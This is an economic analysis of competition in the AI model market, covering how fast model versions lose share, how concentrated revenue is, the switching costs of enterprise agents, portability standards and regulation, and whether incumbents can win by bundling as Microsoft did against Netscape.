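The capability score combines many benchmarks, and its unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much models differ. The estimated sensitivity of market share to this score is 2.74, so a version one unit ahead of an otherwise identical version gets about fifteen times the share (e^2.74). The frontier advances by about 1.03 units a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.82, and a small correction for the version's own market share lowers this to 2.78.

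Rivals improve by about 0.086 units a month, so a version that does not improve loses about a fifth of its remaining share each month (e^(−2.74 × 0.086) ≈ 0.79). After a year, it has about 6 percent of its original share.

These rates are measured in log points. A loss of 1 log point leaves 37 percent of the original share, and a loss of 2.78 leaves 6 percent. Zhang and colleagues directly measured how much share frontier versions lost to other products in a year, without using either number in the formula, and got 2.56 log points. The formula's result of 2.78 was therefore about 8 percent too high.

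Predicting differences between uses is a harder test of the formula. The table gives the half-life for each use, which is the time a frontier version takes to lose half its share of tokens in that use. The predicted half-lives are calculated from the formula's weekly rates.

| Use | Share of tokens | Measured half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
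| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 63 weeks |

The formula does well on average across the twelve uses that Zhang and colleagues studied, but it can be far off for a single use. It fails most clearly for translation, where customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, which hides any later decline. Programmers, who can see when a model fails, switch fastest.

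Under the formula, turnover could also slow if rivals stopped improving their models, or if buyers stopped caring about improvements because the models they have are good enough. There is some sign of the second, as the estimated sensitivity fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. However, Zhang and colleagues note that customers were by then concentrating on a few frontier versions of similar ability.

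Price cuts explain almost none of the decline. Zhang and colleagues report a median gross margin of 73 percent, so serving a customer costs about 27 cents per dollar of sales, and prices are well above the Bertrand level. Labs have competed by releasing better models, which lets each of them charge a profitable price while its newest version is ahead. Narayanan and Kapur's prediction could still hold, because it concerns the period after progress slows. Versions would then last longer, but a lab would have no new advantage to charge for, and price wars would be more likely.

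### What a developer keeps

A developer that loses customers for one version can win them back with the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a separate rate of decline for the capability that a developer carries from one version to the next through its data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained models. They found 47 releases that clearly improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers, then tracked how long the gains lasted. The average gain fell from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

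They put the rate at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, against 3.2 for a single version. (The figure of 3.2 is the middle of several estimates, which run from 2.4 to 3.6.)

| | Half-life | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier version's revenue share | 11 weeks | 4% | under 1% |
| A developer's lead in capability | 12 to 17 months | 50–61% | 25–37% |

A lead of this kind lasts long enough to help with the next few releases, but IBM's mainframe platform survived far longer, for decades. The estimate is also imprecise. For the version of the test that gives the highest rate, the margin of error allows a half-life between six months and four years.

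The second row of the table describes technology, not customers. If customers were locked in, they would stay with a developer after it lost its technical lead. Zhang and colleagues found no measurable decline within a year in the extra revenue from a successful release, even though the technical lead was shrinking. Loyalty or high switching costs would produce this pattern, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial decline.

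Their formula, by contrast, predicts that a developer with 27 percent of the market would keep only about an eighth of that share a year after it stopped releasing new versions. No leading developer has done this.

Leadership on OpenRouter has been more stable than the turnover of model versions suggests. Anthropic had the highest paid revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged between a third and two thirds. It also released 8 of the 30 frontier versions in that period, typically within about a week of a rival's release. Anthropic may therefore have kept its lead by frequently replacing its own models, without having any hold over its customers.

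### Measuring concentration

Anthropic's long lead in revenue seems to contradict the changes of leader that Demirer and colleagues found on the same platform. They counted tokens, however, and Zhang and colleagues counted money. The choice has a large effect on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, on which American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800:

| What the index measures | Index |
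|---|---|
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | about 1,150 |
| Paid revenue on OpenRouter, early 2026 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,500 |
| Tokens for programming, 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| Tokens for translation, 2025 (Demirer and colleagues) | nearly 8,000 |

Suppose five developers each process a fifth of the tokens, but one charges five times as much as the others. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is 2,000 when measured by tokens, but about 3,580 when measured by revenue, because the expensive developer has 56 percent of the revenue. Revenue is the better measure for questions about profits or market power, and the market for AI models is highly concentrated by revenue even among customers who can leave easily.

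Markets for individual uses of AI models are more concentrated than the overall market because different developers lead in different uses. But concentration doesn't prove that buyers are locked in. Translation has the highest concentration index and programming a lower one, yet buyers in both can use the same routing service.

### The buyers missing from these studies

OpenRouter's customers, mostly app developers, are unusually ready to switch. They do not include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use consumer products such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as rates for buyers who are free to leave.

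Large companies probably switch more slowly, because they have to test a new model in each of their systems before relying on it. They also matter a great deal to developers' revenue. About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million with Anthropic in the year to the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

In consumer products, the developer usually changes the default model for everyone on the day of a release. An old version therefore loses its users at least as fast as on OpenRouter, but to the same developer's next version. The finding that rivals take four fifths of the loss would be badly wrong for ChatGPT, where a person can use a dozen versions over several years without changing supplier.

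### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

The labs' total revenues include all these missing customers. The usual measure is the run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $13 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | – |
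| End of October 2026 | – | about $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – |

Anthropic started 2026 with less than half of OpenAI's revenue but had passed OpenAI by the end of July. The figures up to August come from You and Bye. OpenAI's figure for the end of 2025 is the two companies' combined $30 billion minus Anthropic's $9 billion.

OpenAI seemed to be catching up in the autumn, but its growth then stalled. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion, which was still an increase since August. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the figure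 was unchanged at the end of November and that OpenAI's results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their run rates differently, as Pritchard (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*. Anthropic takes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, and extrapolates each to a year. It warns that nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data. As a rough check, Anthropic's reported revenue between July and September was $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year, or $68 billion at an annual rate. That is consistent with a run rate that rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion in October. The difference in method is unlikely to explain why Anthropic overtook OpenAI, because Anthropic's October run rate would have to be 38 percent lower to match OpenAI's.

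OpenAI had more than twice its rival's revenue but lost first place within seven months, so the order of firms was not yet fixed in 2025. This is better evidence than any from OpenRouter because it also covers large contracts and consumer subscriptions.

Anthropic's overtaking OpenAI in revenue doesn't show that customers left OpenAI. Between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026, the two companies' combined revenue run rate grew by about $75 billion. Anthropic gained $56 billion of this and OpenAI about $19 billion, which nearly doubled OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic could therefore have overtaken OpenAI without winning any of its existing customers.

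You and Bye suggest that much of the growth came from coding agents, which became good enough for widespread use when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Most companies that bought a coding agent had no earlier one to replace, so they had little to lose by choosing Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also sold different things. Narayanan and Kapur note that ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, whereas Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from its programming interface in early 2026. Minicomputers and PCs entered the market in a similarly indirect way, growing alongside the mainframe before they threatened it.

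OpenAI's flat revenue since September might mean that existing customers are leaving, or only that fewer new ones are arriving. A run rate doesn't show which, because losing $5 billion of business from old customers and gaining $5 billion from new ones would leave the total unchanged. Finding out would require figures that follow the same customers from one year to the next.

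## Whether AI products and agents can hold their customers

An agent that has spent a year learning how a company's accounts department works is harder to replace than a raw model. Analysts disagree about how much harder, and whether the difference is enough to protect the labs that sell such agents.

### The missing Windows loop

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that AI has nothing like the loop that protected Windows, in which users attracted programs and programs attracted more users. A new AI product calls a model over the internet, and its customers don't know or care which one, just as Snap's users don't care whose cloud it runs on. So even a thousand products built on OpenAI's models would give nobody a reason to use ChatGPT.

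Evans also thought that ChatGPT's users were less attached to it than their number suggested. It had 800 to 900 million weekly users at the time, but only 5 percent of users paid, and 80 percent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Such light users gain hardly anything from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Evans wrote that even for heavy users, memory is "stickiness, not a network effect".

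In the switching condition, memory adds to c, the customer's own cost of leaving, and not to the network benefit. ChatGPT's memory of a person is worth the same to that person whether it has a thousand other users or a billion. A newcomer can therefore overcome this switching cost one customer at a time, starting with people who have no saved memories to lose, whereas a network effect would force it to attract many users before it appealed to any of them.

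Evans accepted that a breakthrough could create a network effect. His main candidate was continuous learning, in which a model would keep improving as people used it.

Some of Evans's account is now out of date. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). By June, in *31 June 2026*, Evans (2026) was himself writing about "Anthropic's product-market fit" and agreed that agentic coding works. But few people yet use the agents that do long pieces of work and so have the best chance of holding customers. OpenAI's two main agents of this kind, ChatGPT Work and Codex, have a little over 35 million weekly users, or about 3 percent of ChatGPT's total.

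### ChatGPT as an app store

In late 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman presented a plan for a complete platform, from chips and data centres up to other companies' apps. Evans doubted that the layers would strengthen one another. He pointed out that the chipmaker TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips but little power over what people build with them.

The ChatGPT account is a better candidate for a network effect. If people used it to sign in to other services, and ChatGPT could act for them there, each new service would make the account more useful. Each new user would also give services another reason to join.

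OpenAI has tried to build something like this several times. Narayanan and Kapur count its GPT Store for customised chatbots as a failure. An app store inside ChatGPT followed in December 2025. The version announced on 29 September 2026 is more detailed, in the view of Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*. It has three main parts:

- Developers can build full apps inside ChatGPT, called plugin extensions. ChatGPT lists them in a directory and recommends them during conversations, as Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, explains.
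- People on the Plus and Pro plans can use their ChatGPT allowance in 16 other products, including the note-taking app Notion.
- Eligible business customers can spend money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from more than 30 partners, including Adobe and Salesforce.

OpenAI announced no system for billing customers or sharing revenue with developers, according to 張 (2026), in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*. Apple's App Store had both.

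Evans had already explained why such a store might not lock anyone in. Many services don't want to become a function inside someone else's product. Instacart, for example, earns all its profit from showing advertisements, which an agent ordering groceries would skip. Developers can also support both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with much less code than they need to write both an iPhone and an Android app.

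People who leave the iPhone lose the apps they bought for it, but Notion works in a browser without a ChatGPT account. The shared allowance could do more to keep subscribers, because anyone who left OpenAI would have to start paying for AI in Notion separately.

### Selling a digital worker

Narayanan and Kapur agree with Evans that no lab has a strong ecosystem yet, but they think labs can hold customers in other ways through the products they build on their models. A lab can embed its product in a customer's data and daily work, sign long contracts, or benefit from users' habits and attachments. Once customers are locked in, the lab may also be able to charge them by result. Both views could be right, since Evans asks whether one lab could dominate everyone, while Narayanan and Kapur ask how hard it would be for a customer to leave.

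They see embedding as most powerful in an agent that works like an employee, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team in a company accumulates knowledge that staff have never written down, and several departments come to depend on the agent. Unless the seller makes that knowledge portable, they write, the agent becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired". OpenAI followed in September with dots, agents that run all day on their own cloud computers. Companies can set up specialist dots for accounting, marketing or legal work, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026).

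Embedding has a weakness too, because most of a company's data sits in systems that the labs don't own, such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* describes a sales version of ChatGPT that connects to Salesforce, HubSpot and other workplace software. A customer that drops ChatGPT loses only what has built up in the agent itself, because its sales records stay in Salesforce, where a rival's agent can read them.

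### What one company would have to move

A hypothetical wholesaler with 200 employees starts in January by using a raw model to draft replies to customers who dispute their invoices. To change models, it would have to edit a line of code and check some sample replies, which would cost $2,000 in staff time.

In March, a customer replaces the raw model with an agent and uploads 40,000 contracts, price lists and old emails. The customer keeps the originals, so moving them elsewhere would mean uploading and organising them again, which would cost $10,000.

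By June, staff have corrected the agent hundreds of times, and it has stored about 60 procedures, such as which customers may pay late and which disputes need a manager. Some of these exist nowhere else. Extracting the procedures and rewriting them for another agent would cost $15,000, and testing that the new agent follows them would cost another $30,000.

In September, the wholesaler lets the agent read its accounts, issue small refunds and open warehouse requests, which requires permissions in twelve systems. A new supplier's agent would start with none of these permissions. Rebuilding the connections would cost $10,000, and a security review would cost $20,000.

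In December, the company signs a contract with a lower price and a minimum spend. If it left straight away, it would still owe $60,000.

| What the company adds | Cost of moving | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Documents | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Procedures | $45,000 | $57,000 |
| Permissions | $30,000 | $87,000 |
| Minimum spend | $60,000 | $147,000 |

Everything in the table is part of c. The network benefit is close to zero because the wholesaler gains little when other firms use the same agent.

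Suppose a rival with a better model offers an agent worth $5,000 a month more to the wholesaler. In January, the wholesaler would have recovered the cost of moving in under two weeks, but in December it would need 29 months, and the rival's advantage would probably shrink in that time. In their study of OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a developer's technical lead halves in 12 to 17 months. If the $5,000 monthly advantage halves every 14 months, it adds up to only about $101,000 however long the wholesaler stays with the rival, so the wholesaler would never recover the cost of moving.

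Customers can therefore be much quicker to switch raw models than agents, even when the same labs make both. A one-year lead is long enough to take most of the customers on OpenRouter, but it may be too short to justify moving an agent. This result depends on the invented costs, and a rival could pay for part of the move to win the wholesaler's business.

### Contracts, habits and payment by result

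A contract's hold on a customer weakens each month, unlike that of the stored procedures, but labs are trying to sign more contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to companies that accept multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel, citing the prospectus Anthropic published before its stock-market flotation. OpenAI's marketplace makes a similar commitment easier to accept, because a customer that has promised to spend more than it needs on OpenAI's own products can put the excess towards software from partners such as DevRev (2026).

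Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts will hold large companies for long, because experienced purchasing departments will insist on exit terms before they sign. Regulators can also read a contract much more easily than they can measure an agent's accumulated knowledge.

So far, Anthropic's customer contracts are small compared with its sales. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the $11.6 billion of second-quarter revenue reported in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). Many customers could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of computing capacity, about 44 times what its customers had committed to spend, which helps explain why it wants longer contracts with them.

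Employees who rely on AI may lose the skill to do a task without it, and they also learn the quirks of one company's product. Narayanan and Kapur treat both as sources of dependence, but only learning the quirks ties a customer to a particular lab, because someone who has forgotten how to write a contract without AI can still use any good model.

Some people also become attached to a model's personality. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o until the company brought it back. Such attachment is an odd protection against competitors, since these users wanted the old model and objected to OpenAI's own replacement. A developer that releases a new model every few months keeps breaking these attachments.

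Trust may matter more in work that is hard to judge. A client often can't tell whether a lawyer's advice was good, even years later, and so chooses by reputation. Narayanan and Kapur suggest, more speculatively, that buyers may also choose AI by reputation for writing and for decisions that call for judgment. Code is easier to judge because a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

Charging by result doesn't hold customers by itself, but it could let a lab earn more from those who already find it hard to leave. For example, a lab might charge a business for each customer complaint that the lab's agent resolves. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence". But results are hard to define. The business can put three problems into one complaint to save two fees, and the lab can mark complaints as resolved when they are not.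 Narayanan and Kapur think this kind of pricing is unlikely to spread soon, partly because the labs don't yet know their customers' businesses well enough to measure results.

### What a shared protocol makes portable

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI systems to outside software and data. Linking ten assistants to a hundred tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but with MCP it takes 110 implementations, one for each assistant and each tool. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. In December 2025, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation.

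Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which it gave to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, instead lets one company's agent pass a task to another's. No single lab owns either standard, so none can use ownership to shut out a rival, as IBM tried to do with the expansion slots of its PS/2.

MCP would save the wholesaler most of the $10,000 it needs for new connections. It would not move the procedures, repeat the security review or end the contract, so about $137,000 of the cost would remain. Permissions don't move either. ChatGPT users approve access one plugin at a time (杨, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*) and would have to do the same again in another product.

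Labs can also add their own features on top of a shared protocol. OpenAI is adding support for a proposed MCP feature that starts an automated task when something happens in another app, such as a new item appearing on a project board. If every lab adopts the feature, these triggers could become portable. But OpenAI decides which apps ChatGPT recommends, and the interactive panels that developers build for ChatGPT are specific to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August describe how people can share a scheduled task for others to copy and adapt, though the copy still runs in ChatGPT.

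OpenAI has published the code for the agent framework behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots. Other companies can therefore run similar software, but the code does not give them access to what a customer's dot has learned.

The history of the PC suggests that a shared standard tends to move lock-in rather than end it, since buyers no longer tied to IBM were still tied to Microsoft. MCP makes it easy to connect tools to agents, but the agents' stored procedures and memory remain hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapur describe a better outcome for customers, in which open standards keep the software that coordinates agents simple and easy to swap. More of the value would then go to the companies that use AI and the specialists who install it for them.

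The memories an assistant keeps about a person are already fairly easy to move, because they are mostly short notes in plain text. The person can ask one assistant to write out what it has stored about them and give the result to another. Anthropic's import feature for Claude works this way. A company's agent is harder to copy because its knowledge is spread across instructions, corrections, past cases and permissions, and the company has to check that the new agent acts on it correctly.

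### Whether AI makes it cheap to leave

Evans also suggests in passing that if two chatbots use different standards, a developer could have AI write the code for both, and he asks what that would do to lock-in.

AI could greatly weaken the kind of lock-in that protected Windows by reducing the cost of adapting programs to other systems. In the earlier example, BeOS had too few users for a publisher to recover the $500,000 cost of adapting a program. If AI had cut that cost to $50,000, 100,000 users would have been enough, and BeOS would have got the program.

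The effect on the wholesaler is smaller. Of its $147,000, about $37,000 pays for changing code, reloading documents, rewriting procedures and rebuilding connections. The rest pays for testing, the security review and the contract. If AI cut the $37,000 by 90 percent, the total would fall to about $114,000, which is still more than the rival's advantage is worth.

Once the contract ends, though, the wholesaler could move without AI for $87,000 and recover that cost in about 40 months. With AI, the move would cost $54,000, which the wholesaler would recover in about 15 months. Cheap conversion could therefore matter most at renewal, when a customer can leave without a penalty.

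AI might also reduce the cost of testing. The wholesaler could run both agents on last year's disputes and compare their decisions, though someone would still have to judge the cases where they disagreed. But labs can use the same cheap programming to connect their agents to more of a customer's systems, which would leave the customer more to move when switching. There is very little evidence so far from actual migrations to show which effect is larger.

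### Growth and retention

Anthropic's customers appear very loyal. The company had net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. This means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were now paying, in total, about nine times as much as they had then.

The figure is a poor guide to how many customers stayed. Suppose ten customers paid $100 each last year, or $1,000 in total. Five then leave, and the other five increase their spending to $1,800 each. Total payments are now $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900 percent, although half of the customers have gone. Gross revenue retention, which ignores increases in spending, would be 50 percent. Gross retention is the more useful measure of whether customers can leave, but little public information on it is available for any of the labs.

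Even perfect gross retention would not prove lock-in. Companies that are spending nine times as much on a product probably like it, and few of them had a reason to leave. Distinguishing lock-in from satisfaction would require seeing what customers do when a rival's product is clearly better.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a partial test of whether AI developers can hold their customers. Revenue grew 45 percent from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, after growing about 144 percent the quarter before. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slowdown to a period in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, spending depends heavily on quality. But the slowdown could have come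 entirely from new projects going to OpenAI while existing work stayed with Anthropic.

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so whatever customers have built around Claude hasn't stopped them from replacing the underlying model. The preparation that lets a company change from one Claude model to the next should also make it easier to test a rival's. But the figure is also consistent with customers being tied to the product rather than the model, in which case they would accept each new Claude model without considering OpenAI's.

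Investment analysts disagree about how well Anthropic can hold its customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note from before the public prospectus, held that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was so deeply embedded in the systems companies use to test and release software that changing the model would not dislodge it. The note put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54 percent. Harrison Rolfes, a senior analyst at PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic still needed to create switching costs, and that there was "always a back and forth" between it and OpenAI.

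A high market share doesn't by itself show that a product is embedded in its customers' work. Coding also works against lock-in, because the code an agent writes sits in the customer's own files, where any other agent can read it. Outside coding, Anthropic's business users may not yet depend much on its products. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that those who don't write code spend less than $75 a month each on average. An office can depend on a cheap product, but agents that did the work of several employees would probably cost more.

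Businesses are also willing to try another supplier. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, a spending-management company, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Many of these businesses may have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI.

Anthropic also reaches some of its customers through other companies. Amazon and Google handled 48 percent of its sales between January and September, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Amazon now offers managed agents from OpenAI on the same cloud service that sells Claude. A company that buys through Amazon could therefore change labs and keep its cloud provider, its billing arrangement and some of its security arrangements. When a company does this, Amazon has a stronger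 hold on it than the lab does.

### Portability rules now or later

Narayanan and Kapur think governments should act while customers can still leave easily. They recommend common technical standards, a right for customers to take their data elsewhere, and a requirement that sellers disclose the cost of switching. The wholesaler's case supports acting early. In March, a rule requiring agents to export what they store would have applied to 40,000 documents that the company already had. By December, the rule would have had to cover procedures that the seller had never designed for export, and the seller would have had more revenue to lose by complying.

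There is also a reasonable case for waiting before requiring portability. The lead in revenue changed hands within seven months in 2026, so customers are hardly trapped yet. Nobody knows what form an agent's memory will take in three years, and a required format might preserve a poor design. Disk-drive makers tried many designs before one became dominant, and a regulator choosing in the late 1970s could easily have picked a losing one. Portability also carries a security risk, because a file containing a company's procedures and permissions would be very useful to a thief. Farrell and Klemperer's work implies that a rule making it easy to leave would also shrink any early discounts labs offer to win customers.

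These objections apply mainly to rules that require a specific technical format. They are much weaker against a rule that lets customers get a readable copy of their own documents, instructions, corrections and activity records but leaves the format to the seller. AI strengthens the case for this simpler rule, because a rival's model can probably interpret an untidy export that programmers would once have needed months to convert.

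Authorities have so far dealt mostly with the cloud companies that AI developers rely on. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a report that partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic could raise switching costs for AI developers. In July 2025, an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that customers had difficulty switching between clouds, and recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Narayanan and Kapur want both bodies to examine AI products and agents.

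The European Union has gone furthest on portability. Its Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch since September 2025, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. The law covers software supplied over the internet, so it may well apply to hosted agents. It gives customers a right to their exportable data, but providers can withhold some data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets. How easily a customer can switch agents could depend on whether the procedures its agent has learned count as the customer's data, which it could take to a rival, or as the provider's technology, in which case it would have to teach a new agent from the beginning.

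## Whether incumbents can win by distribution

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple reach billions of people through search, office software, social networks and phones. A company that adds an AI assistant to a product people already use may take users from ChatGPT without making a better assistant. Among AI assistants, OpenAI has the established product and Google is the entrant, although Google is much older and richer.

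### How a bundle takes a market

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2011) sets out the standard theory of how a company with a platform in one market can enter a neighbouring one. The company copies the target's product and bundles the copy with its own. Economists usually expect a newcomer to need revolutionary technology to beat a platform protected by network effects and switching costs, but envelopment is another way to enter.

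RealNetworks, for example, had more than 90 percent of the market for streaming media software in 1998. Microsoft then built a media player into Windows and added the matching server software to its business system at no extra charge. Microsoft's version was not much better than Real's, but most of Real's users already had Windows, and Real quickly lost market share.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose one firm sells an operating system and another sells a browser, and neither product costs anything to copy. There are 100 customers, who value each product at anything between $0 and $100, and how much a customer values one product is unrelated to how much they value the other. Each firm earns the most by charging $50, which brings it 50 customers and $2,500.

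The first firm now makes an equally good browser and sells it only together with the operating system, for $100. Everyone who values the operating system at more than $50 prefers the bundle to the rival's browser alone. The rival keeps the 25 people who want a browser but care little for the operating system, and its revenue falls to $1,250. The first firm loses some customers who wanted only the operating system, but 37 or 38 people buy the bundle, which raises the firm's revenue to about $3,750.

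Cutting prices doesn't help the browser firm much, because someone who values the operating system at $90 will stay with the bundle until the firm's browser costs less than $10. If the attacker had sold its browser separately, any discount would have won that person back.

The attack is strongest when the same people want both products. If those who value the operating system most also value the browser most, the attacker can take the whole browser market without offering a discount. The attack is harder when the two products serve the same broad purpose, because few people will pay full price for both, so the attacker has to save money by making them together. A search engine and a chatbot probably serve the same broad purpose, and Google can run both on the same data centres and web index.

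In a 2010 draft of the paper, Eisenmann and colleagues rated 42 attempts at envelopment. The attacker largely displaced its target in only four, established itself while the target kept its position in 30, and failed or was doing badly in eight. These aren't reliable success rates, because they chose the cases to develop the theory. Some of the surviving targets also declined later.

Microsoft was responsible for two of the four displacements, and Google for five of the eight poor results. Google's failures included Orkut, a competitor to Facebook, and Buzz, a competitor to Twitter that Google had placed inside Gmail. OpenAI has less protection from Google than Facebook had, because people who left Facebook for Orkut also left their friends behind, and people who move from ChatGPT to Gemini don't.

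### Microsoft against Netscape

Netscape released its Navigator browser at the end of 1994. On 26 May 1995, Bill Gates wrote in "The Internet Tidal Wave", a memo to Microsoft's senior staff, that Netscape had about 70 percent of browser use. He gave the internet "the highest level of importance" and warned that Netscape's plans could make the underlying operating system a commodity. That would have removed the applications barrier to entry that protected Windows.

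Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, included it in the copies of Windows 95 that it licensed to computer makers, and forbade them to remove it. Netscape charged many customers for its browser, Navigator, until January 1998. At that point, Navigator came with only four of the 60 product lines offered by the 15 largest computer makers.

According to the estimates Microsoft used, Navigator's share fell from above 80 percent in January 1996 to 55 percent in November 1997, while Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to 36 percent. But Explorer also improved greatly in those years, so these figures don't separate the effect of distribution from the effect of quality.

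Judge Jackson's findings in the antitrust case include a more useful comparison. AOL and CompuServe, two large internet providers, had agreed to favour Explorer. Explorer's share of use among their subscribers rose from 22 percent in January 1997 to 87 percent in August 1998. Among subscribers to providers with no known restriction of this kind, it rose from 20 to 30 percent. Both groups could get the same two browsers and mostly used Windows, so most of the difference probably came from the agreements. But AOL's customers were less experienced than most, and may have been more willing to accept whatever browser came with the service.

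Netscape was still gaining users while this happened, because the internet was growing fast. The number of Americans with Navigator rose from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. AOL agreed to buy the company in November 1998.

The Justice Department and 20 states did not sue until May 1998, when Explorer was already close to overtaking Navigator. In 2000 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court overturned that order in June 2001, though it agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. By the time a settlement allowed computer makers to promote rival browsers and required Microsoft to disclose some of its programming interfaces, Explorer had most of the market.

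Winning the browser market brought Microsoft surprisingly little. Many people used Explorer to reach Google, because typing Google's address was as easy as typing Microsoft's. Microsoft later made its own search engine, Bing, the default in its browsers, but Bing has only about 5 percent of searches, according to a figure from the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. A place on the Windows desktop didn't help in phones, which were a separate market. Explorer itself lost its lead to Google's Chrome in 2012, although it still came with every new Windows PC.

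### Whether ChatGPT is another Netscape

Evans reports that many people in the technology industry compare ChatGPT to Netscape, and he sees an important similarity between the products. A browser and a chatbot are each little more than an input box and an output box. Engineers can improve the technology behind the boxes, but it's hard to make the product itself distinctive. He thinks the last successful new ideas in browsers were tabs and a single bar for searches and addresses. When users can't tell products apart, competition shifts to brand and distribution, and he cited the gains of Gemini and Meta AI as evidence that this was already happening.

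The switching condition gives the same result. ChatGPT's network benefit is close to zero, so Gemini only has to be better by enough to outweigh the trouble of switching. Most of that trouble disappears when the assistant is already on someone's phone.

But Netscape was a much weaker company than OpenAI. Its revenue in 1997 was a little over half a billion dollars, roughly a hundredth of OpenAI's current run rate, and much of it came from selling a product that Microsoft gave away. ChatGPT has faced free rivals for most of its existence, and people still pay for it. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users when it announced a $110 billion funding round.

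ChatGPT is also easier to reach than Navigator was. A ten-megabyte program took over 45 minutes to download on a typical modem in 1996, so most people used the browser that came with their computer. ChatGPT works in any browser and on both iPhones and Android phones. In the envelopment model's terms, Google can't sell an all-or-nothing bundle, because anyone can search with Google and ask ChatGPT questions without paying for either. Easy access also helps Google, since a ChatGPT user can try Gemini in seconds.

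Another difference is that one more copy of Explorer cost Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every answer from an assistant uses computing power, so a company that gives a strong model to a billion people may pay heavily for it. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google removed two of the three models it had offered to free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, the weakest. Google sells Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only through paid plans. It gave no reason for the removal, but cost is the most likely one.

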